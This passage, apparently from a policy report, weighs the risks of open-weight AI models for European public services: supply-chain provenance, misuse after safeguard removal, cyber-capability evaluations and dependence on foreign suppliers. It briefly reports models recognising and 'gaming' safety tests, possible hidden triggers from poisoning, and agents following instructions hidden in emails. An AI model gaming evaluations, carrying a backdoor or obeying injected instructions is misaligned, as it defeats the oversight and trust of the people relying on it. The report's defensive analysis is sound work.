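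Another problem is that models can recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

Observing how a model behaves also doesn't show why it behaves that way. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a study in which DeepSeek wrote worse code when the request contained terms that are politically sensitive in China (FDD, 2025). FDD treated this as part of a threat of influence and espionage. Insecure code is a concern for users whatever its cause, and the effect resembles a hidden trigger. But it might be an unintended side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects.

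### The House chairs' report

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report draws on documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

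The two committees found that these models were already in wide use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have shown how much they used the models.

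The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. American carriers bought their products because they were cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove them. The chairs think models could be harder to trace, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. This concern about provenance is sound, and it applies to open-weight models from any country.

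The comparison works less well for remote control. A supplier that maintains network equipment may have continuing access to it, while a downloaded model needs no connection to its developer. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the model on American servers. A hidden trigger would still work on an isolated server, because an attacker would only need to get the right text into the model's input.

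The House Homeland Security Committee also concludes that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The poisoning research shows this is possible, but not that any Chinese developer has planted anything. Some of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot assess. The chairs also cite a September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on answers taken from American ones. If the agencies are right, the public record of how those models were made is incomplete, but the accusation does not identify a security flaw in them.

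| Concern about a Chinese open-weight model | Basis | Does self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows instructions hidden in an email | Measured in the weights; varies greatly between models | No |
| Answers repeat official Chinese positions | Measured in the weights; varies with the language | No |
| The developer receives users' questions and documents | A risk of the developer's online service | Yes, if the server sends nothing out |
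| The developer has planted a hidden trigger | Technically possible; not shown by the public evaluations | No |
| Beijing will use dependence on the models as leverage | Political inference from Chinese policy and past cases | Existing copies keep working; later versions may not be available |

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, an inventory of the components in AI systems, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A public body could usefully apply the last two to every model it runs. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made a broader political argument when he presented the DeepSeek results, saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but for a European ministry, foreign AI includes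 American models.

### Unsafe files and exposed servers

Some of the most immediate dangers in a downloaded model come from its files rather than its answers. Many developers used to store weights in pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. The computer runs those instructions while loading the file, so an attacker can upload what looks like a useful model and take control of the machine of anyone who opens it. The newer safetensors format removes this danger by storing the numbers without executable instructions. Some models also come with their own programs, which users should inspect as they would any other code from a stranger.

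To use a model, an organisation also needs a server program that loads the weights and passes questions to them. Some of these programs require no password unless an administrator sets one. If a server without a password is reachable from the internet, strangers can use the model at the owner's expense and perhaps read or change its files.

Server programs can also have ordinary security flaws. In May 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models, that could let attackers run their own commands on a server. As with PHP, outsiders found the flaw and the maintainers fixed it quickly, in this case within days, but many users were slow to update. Weeks later, Wiz still found many servers on the open internet running the old version.

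### Checks for an organisation that runs a model

Resilient Cyber recommends treating a downloaded model as an untrusted component, whoever made it. The newsletter's author sees less reason to fear that a self-hosted model will send data home, since its host can block the connection, than to fear what someone may have built into the weights. For a public body, that approach leads to checks such as these:

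1. Record the model's provenance: its developer, exact version, base model, later modifications and whatever the developer discloses about its training data. An AI bill of materials is a standard way to list these components. If a supplier has renamed a model, the contract should require it to disclose the original.
2. Download the files from the developer's own account and compare their cryptographic fingerprints with the published ones. A match shows that nobody changed the files on the way, but not that the developer's original is safe.
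3. Use a format that cannot run code, and open new models first on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or personal data.
4. Keep the model server off the public internet, require a login, block outgoing connections it does not need, and install its security updates promptly.
5. Test the model on the organisation's own tasks and in its own languages. Staff can hide instructions in realistic letters and see whether the model follows them, then check whether its answers get worse when a request mentions a sensitive subject.
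6. Limit what the model can do. An assistant that drafts replies but cannot send them will do less harm if an attacker hijacks it or sets off a trigger that no test found.
7. Keep logs of unusual behaviour, and make a named person responsible for following reports about the model and its server software. That person should repeat the tests before installing a new version and keep the old one in case the correction makes the service worse.

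## Misuse of openly released models

A careful host can protect itself from a flawed open-weight model, but its checks do nothing about other people who download the same file to cause harm. This is the critics' main objection to open release, and it has four premises:

1. People can remove the safeguards from released weights.
2. The developer cannot see what anyone does with them.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
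4. Some models are capable enough to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The first three are true of almost every open-weight model, including many too weak to be dangerous. The fourth is true of only some, but the number grows as models improve.

### The four premises

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check questions and answers. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filters, and a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, and that the concern is a determined minority. But Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced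 groups, because those models need expensive hardware.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also helped write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and attack systems, The Decoder reports.

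The developer of a closed model can also monitor its customers. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more broadly. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer of a downloaded model has no accounts to limit or close. AI companies detect criminals by monitoring their own services, so the shortage of known cases involving open-weight models is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

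Closed models are also vulnerable to misuse. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that defeats the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Developers of closed models can at least respond by changing the safeguards for all users. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the most sophisticated attackers.

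A site such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass it on. Developers therefore cannot undo a release, although they can publish a withheld model later. This is a good reason to wait when a few more weeks of testing could settle whether a model is dangerous. It is a weaker reason to delay indefinitely, which deprives researchers and hospitals of the model and achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one.

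The evidence that models can help attackers is strongest for hacking and less direct for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These tests did not show that the models would provide such help.

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is their use to make child sexual abuse material. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated material of this kind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish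 that the attackers used open-weight models, because an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed one.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. For example, a model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little danger, because library books and instructional videos already explain it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess marginal risk. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then looks for evidence of what the release would add. The assessor also asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

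| | Criminals attack a poorly defended company network | A novice tries to make a known pathogen | Someone produces AI-generated abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing alternatives | Hired hackers, ordinary hacking tools, older open-weight models, closed models if the attacker can get past their safeguards | Textbooks, scientific papers, search engines, older models | Older open-weight image generators; closed services that try to block such requests |
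| Existing defences | Prompt updates, multi-factor login, divided networks, offline backups | Suppliers that screen orders for DNA, checks on customers, disease monitoring, stocks of medicine | Detection tools, removal by platforms, criminal law |
| What a capable new release could add | Cheap, skilled work with no account for anyone to close | Tailored advice without refusals; its value in a real laboratory is uncertain | More realistic images, made in private |

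The same release can carry a large marginal risk for one threat and almost none for another. A language model that writes excellent exploits may give no help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. The marginal risk for each threat also depends on the defences against it. Advice on making a pathogen, for example, is less useful to a novice if every DNA supplier screens its orders.

People often disagree about marginal risk because they choose different baselines. A fair comparison is between what an attacker could get from the new model and what they could get from existing ones. Suppose a new open-weight model is slightly worse at hacking than a closed model that anyone can pay to use. Releasing it could still add risk, because a criminal can use all of the open-weight model's abilities, but only as much of the closed model's as its safeguards and monitoring allow. An assessor who compared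 only the two models' abilities would miss this risk.

The baseline also moves with every release, since each new model becomes one of the "existing alternatives" with which the next is compared. If ten successive releases each made a certain attack 5 per cent more likely than before, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the attack would end up 63 per cent more likely. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the trend across releases as well as each individual model.

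In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with the alternatives. When a report says that open models have "no demonstrated marginal risk", it is therefore often because nobody has made the comparison.

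### The American advice of 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the best-known official judgment in favour of open release. President Biden had asked it to study models with widely available weights. Judging them by marginal risk, it concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew.

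The NTIA's conclusion was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but both policy and the evidence have since changed. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. Chinese developers now release many of the leading open-weight models, so American restrictions on American companies would achieve less than they might have in 2024. Open-weight models have moved closer to closed ones in hacking ability, and the best closed models can now take over simulated company networks without human help. An advocate who relies on the NTIA's conclusion today has to show that it still holds.

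Researchers have also done some of the work the agency thought was missing. In August 2025 alone, one team published a test of how dangerous malicious users could make an open-weight model, and another published a test of whether developers could build a model without dangerous knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it had the model practise on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden piece of text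 to find.

The researchers then made the two comparisons that a marginal-risk assessment needs. They first compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both biology and hacking, and found that gpt-oss did worse. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. They also compared gpt-oss with the best existing open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly ahead on some tests, but on most tests at least one of the other models came close to matching it. In hacking, it did not exceed what open-weight models could already do. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the model.

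This is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into, not just how the model behaves at release. The second comparison was also strict in one respect, since OpenAI compared its specially trained version with other companies' models as released, which if anything exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

The test still has important limits. OpenAI was judging its own product, although three outside expert groups reviewed the method. The test measured performance on questions and puzzles, not whether a novice with the model would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI could also try only the training methods available in 2025.

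When the Chinese company Z.ai upgraded GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for real flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, according to KrASIA. The underlying base model had not changed. Z.ai attributes the gain to more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Other well-equipped teams might achieve something similar with weights that are already public, so a worst-case test of a model can become out of date even if the model itself stays the same.

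### Filtering dangerous material from training data

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals with further training, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. A first filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then judged those documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

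The filtered models did poorly on questions that test knowledge relevant to biological threats, but the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (each step is one round of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as the best such safeguard the team tested.

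These results are probably the most encouraging for anyone who wants to release weights responsibly. Filtering costs little, its effect carries over to every copy of the model, and it doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the model. But it has to be done before training, so it can't help with models that are already public. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The experiment used small models and exam-style questions, so it does not show how well filtering would work in a model many times larger.

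Later research on other models has had more mixed results. In October 2026, AISI reported on filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with proteins instead of ordinary language. It found that filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand further training.

Filtering training data is also less useful against hacking, because removing what a model knows about software flaws makes it worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. A developer can remove most text about dangerous pathogens and still have an excellent office assistant. Filtering is the most durable safeguard now available, but it helps least with hacking, where open-weight models are catching up most visibly.

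### How far open models lag in hacking

Three groups have estimated that open-weight models take roughly half a year to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

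AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI does not know whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to carry out a long plan.

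The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices matter because criminals can attack many targets and need only a few successes.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a clear step up from earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

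OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the security company MindFort. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

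The table adds Epoch's lag to the release dates. The last column is an inference, not a finding by Epoch or AISI.

| Closed model | Announced or released | Result in AISI's test | When an open-weight model might match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Took over a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts | Early October to early November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Took over a better-defended network in every completed run | Early March to early April 2027 |

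The first period has passed, so the inference can be partly checked, and the published tests don't confirm it. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July but was far behind the leading American models. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 is the best candidate, but Z.ai announced it in mid-August, and counting back six to seven months gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at carrying out a complete attack. By late October AISI had not announced that any open-weight model had finished The Last Ones.

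A newer open-weight model may have reached that level without a public test, or the lag may have grown when closed models suddenly improved. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. The dates in the table are therefore better for planning than for forecasting, since an organisation that is ready by March 2027 loses little if such a model is not released until the summer.

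AISI switched off the closed models' hacking safeguards for these tests, so the results are a less reliable guide to what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. But switching them off makes the tests more relevant to the risk from open weights, because a criminal could also remove the safeguards from an equally capable downloaded model.

### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have several months to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can download something similar. On this view, keeping the most capable models closed at first is worthwhile even if open-weight models always catch up, because attacks fail once the weaknesses they target are fixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience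 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The opposing view is that the lag is too short to be much use. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking models to well-meaning users. If so, arguing about who may use one closed model distracts from preparing defences.

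The record of repairs supports the sceptics. By November, seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic's public ledger listed as fixed only about 4 per cent of the flaws its models had found. A hospital with old, unmaintained equipment will not be much safer after seven months than after one.

Epoch's researchers have also shown that a much shorter interval can matter more. Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model reverse-engineered them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Anderson's balance between attackers and defenders does not hold here, because the published fix helped the attacker during the days or weeks before users could install it. Projects can shorten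 that interval by shipping security fixes sooner after publishing them, whereas they cannot control the release of foreign models.

In the months before an open-weight model catches up with the best closed models, organisations that can use the closed ones have the advantage. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a selected group, which was unlikely to include a small town council. An open-weight model that such a council can run on its own machines may be the first strong tool it gets, though attackers get it on the same day. Tse and colleagues count this wider access for defenders as one of the main security benefits of open release.

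The lag is useful mostly to organisations that already have staff, access and a list of repairs to make. How useful it is to everyone else depends on whether suppliers and governments use the time on their behalf.

### Staged release and thresholds

A developer can create some preparation time by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions, then let more people use the model over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai announced the plan on 14 August, and Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model by 16 October, so the process took at most about nine weeks.

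Nine weeks is enough for partners to find serious problems while the developer can still withhold the weights, but it gives everyone else little time to prepare. By the end of October, Epoch had used the model to build its Firefox exploits. A staged release delays the risk and may reveal it, but reduces it only if someone acts on what the early testers find.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, proposes rules for when to stop. It sorts models into three zones:

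| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users while evaluation continues |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The framework sets lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A hacking ability that might be acceptable in a closed model could put an open-weight model in the red zone, because the developer can no longer refuse requests or close accounts once the weights are released. For the same reason, under the framework, developers should judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

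Under the framework, whether a model is acceptable to release also depends on society's defences. A model that is too dangerous to release now might become acceptable if most companies installed security updates within a day. This is sensible in principle, but the framework relies on overall judgment rather than a number, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, cites its own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and would apply the rules to its own products.

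The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, because they add little to what already exists. This advice could be wrong during rapid progress. The frontier moved so far between April and December 2026 that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would now be well below it, yet such a model could still take over a weakly defended network for anyone who downloaded it. How much a model is checked should depend first on what it can do to real targets, and only then on how it compares with the latest closed model.

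Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to inform governments, so they make no policy recommendation on thresholds. But they say developers should not release weights without evaluating the risks, including those that arise when someone removes the safeguards. They also think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Most models a public body needs to summarise letters or answer routine questions probably belong in that group. The hard cases are the few open-weight models closest to the frontier. Their developers should have to show the results of a worst-case test before publishing the weights.

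## Control over a public service built on AI

A public body that needs a model only for routine work has less reason to worry about misuse than about whether the supplier, or the supplier's government, will change or withdraw a model its services depend on. European politicians usually discuss this risk as a question of digital sovereignty. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), quotes an official definition of the term as the EU's capacity to "exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to the rest of the world.

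That is too broad to help a ministry choose a model. In practice a ministry can have, or lack, four kinds of control:

- **Data:** where questions and documents go, who can read them and how long anyone keeps them.
- **Availability:** whether the model will still work next month.
- **Behaviour and version:** whether the model changes only when the ministry decides.
- **Future development:** whether the ministry can influence the next version, or carry on without the developer.

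How much of each it has depends on the arrangement.

| | Closed model used online | Closed model hosted locally under contract | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Goes to the supplier, under the supplier's terms and the laws that bind it | Stays on the ministry's machines if the software sends nothing out | Stays on the ministry's machines if the software sends nothing out |
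| Availability | The supplier or its government can end access at once | Depends on the licence, on whether the software needs the supplier's permission to run, and on the laws that bind the supplier | The existing copy keeps running |
| Behaviour and version | The supplier can change or retire the model | Normally fixed between updates; the contract decides what the ministry may alter | The ministry chooses when to change it and can fine-tune it |
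| Future development | No more influence than any other customer | Whatever the contract promises | The ministry can adapt the weights it has, but cannot steer the developer's next model |

Control over data depends more on whether a model is hosted locally or used online than on whether it is open or closed. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5, released in June 2026, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry that forbids outside storage of citizens' files could not have used the model on those terms.

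According to the European Commission's proposal for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Foreign laws can require these companies to hand over data wherever they keep it, so renting servers in Europe does not always prevent foreign access.

### The June 2026 suspension

The Commission published that proposal on 3 June 2026, warning that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services in Europe. The US government made such a decision on 12 June.

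Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details.

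The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a customer could not have predicted the order by asking whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

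Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says only that the company would restore access on those platforms "as quickly as possible". On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

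Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch".

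### What a ministry would have lost

If a European ministry had built a service on Fable 5 and used the model online, the service would have stopped that Friday night. Its programmers could have switched to an older Anthropic model, with somewhat worse answers, if they had already tested one as a substitute. If the service worked only with Fable 5, the public might have waited 19 days for it to return.

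Few ministries were probably in that position, because the model was three days old. A ministry using one of Anthropic's older models would have lost nothing. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of harm to European public services, but it does show that a foreign government can cut off a commercial model within hours, without telling the people who depend on it why.

The ministry would also have got back a slightly different service, because the relaunched model had a new filter. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users said performance was worse, but such accounts are weak evidence without a controlled comparison.

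The outcome is less certain for a closed model hosted locally. No ministry is known to have had Fable 5 on its own servers. If one had, and the software did not need regular permission from Anthropic, the model would have kept working. But nearly everyone in a European ministry is a foreign national under American law, so Anthropic might have had to tell the ministry to stop using the model, and the ministry's lawyers would have had to decide whether to comply. Updates and technical support would probably have ended either way.

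A European supplier would have been safer, because the order was addressed to an American company. A ministry with a local copy of a closed European model could have carried on as usual.

Ministries should be wary of arrangements that only look local. American cloud companies offer "sovereign clouds", which are meant to give European customers more protection from foreign interference. The Dutch think tank Clingendael argues in *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) that these offers don't resolve European concerns about confidentiality and continuity. Before signing, a ministry should ask whether it will hold a complete copy of the model's weights, whether the software stops working if it loses contact with the supplier, and what happens if a government forbids the supplier to serve the ministry.

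A ministry running an open-weight model would have noticed nothing on 12 June, but its model would have been less capable than Fable 5, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The ministry would have accepted a permanent, moderate disadvantage to avoid a sudden loss. That trade-off is reasonable for a service that summarises letters, but not for a security team that needs the best available tool for finding flaws. The team could reasonably use the closed model while it is available and keep an open-weight one in reserve.

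### The costs of running it yourself

A ministry that hosts its own model takes over work that the supplier used to do. Its staff have to secure the server, install updates, watch for hijacked agents and keep the service running when hardware fails. A large cloud company has specialists on duty all night, while a small town may have two technicians who also handle other IT work. The town's self-hosted model could easily be less secure than a closed model accessed online.

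EPRS notes that organisations without a cloud provider have to buy and maintain their own equipment, which is expensive and less flexible. A small language model can run on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers. Several towns could share the cost of one well-staffed public data centre, though each would then depend on whoever ran it.

Those servers also contain imported chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the processors used for AI, and factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones. The US government already restricts their export to China. If it did the same to Europe, the ministry's existing machines would keep working, but it could not easily replace or add to them. The ministry would have perhaps a few years to adapt rather than a few hours, which is better than the June suspension but well short of independence. The Commission wants to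 triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and filling the new centres with American processors would move some of the dependence from services to hardware.

### When the developer stops releasing

The developer of an open-weight model is not obliged to publish another. It may run out of money, decide to sell access instead, or need permission from its government.

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so China's export rules matter to public services built on them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through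 open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The Chinese draft does nearly the opposite of the American order, which cut off online access. Under the draft, a European ministry could still send questions to a Chinese company's servers, the arrangement that gives it least control over its data. It could also keep using weights that the developer had already published. But a developer might need a licence before releasing a new model abroad, and nobody yet knows how often officials would refuse or how long they would take. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

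If a ministry stopped receiving new models, its existing model would still do the same work. But newer models would surpass it, the developer would no longer correct its flaws, and attackers would have more time to learn its weaknesses. The ministry would eventually need to move to another model, but it could choose when.

### Why use without participation needs an exit plan

Baker argues that an organisation running a Chinese model on European servers does not gain the knowledge that comes from helping to make it, and has no say in the next version. She therefore recommends that anyone who adopts a model that lacks a collaborative development process have an exit plan.

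Her reasoning comes from software, where users who dislike a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. In a collaborative project, some users have worked on the code for years and would be able to do this. The project's leaders know that, so they have a reason to take those users' views seriously. Users who have only downloaded the finished product have the same legal right to fork it but few of the skills needed.

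Her example of a successful fork is MariaDB, which began as a copy of the database program MySQL. MySQL's owners sold their company to another firm, which Oracle later bought. MySQL's founders did not trust Oracle's plans, so they copied the open code and continued developing it as MariaDB. A company built around MariaDB later struggled and was bought by a private equity firm, but a separate foundation looked after the code and development continued. The fork succeeded in large part because the people who left had written the original.

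Forking a model is harder than forking software. A ministry can fine-tune the last weights it received, perhaps to improve the model's Greek or teach it new forms, but it will rarely have the data, computing power and skills to train a successor. For most public bodies, leaving an open-weight model will therefore mean switching to another model.

Switching to another model can be slow, as DoorDash's estimate of six months for one embedded model suggests. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and staff have to repeat their tests. Lock-in, the dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave, can therefore arise even when the model is free and there is no contract.

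Baker sees a further risk in the harness, the program around a model that gives it memory and lets it use tools. Model companies increasingly supply their own harnesses. If they tie the harness closely to the model, a customer who wants to switch models will have to rebuild the whole system. Anthropic's open standard, the Model Context Protocol, already covers how models connect to outside resources, but Baker thinks the link between model and harness needs new standards.

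She doesn't say what an exit plan should contain. A useful one would probably name a replacement that staff have already tried on the service's own tasks. The ministry would keep its test questions, instructions and fine-tuning data in a reusable form, and would practise a switch to learn roughly how long one takes. None of this is specific to open models, and a ministry that uses a closed model online needs the plan more because it may have to switch overnight.

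How much effort to put into control depends on the service. Baker suggests that some government work, such as national security, may require understanding every aspect of a model, while compromise could be more acceptable in tools that citizens use every day.

### What the EU would require

The European Commission acknowledges that the EU's AI Act does not deal with sovereignty. In June 2026, it tried to fill the gap with a package that included an Open Source Strategy and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA).

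In *The EU Open Source Strategy*, the European Commission aims to make public administrations "anchor users and contributors" through purchasing guidance and tenders that are friendlier to open source. It also plans a funding instrument for maintaining critical components, which would address the kind of neglect that led to Heartbleed. The strategy is a policy document and does not oblige any ministry to choose open source.

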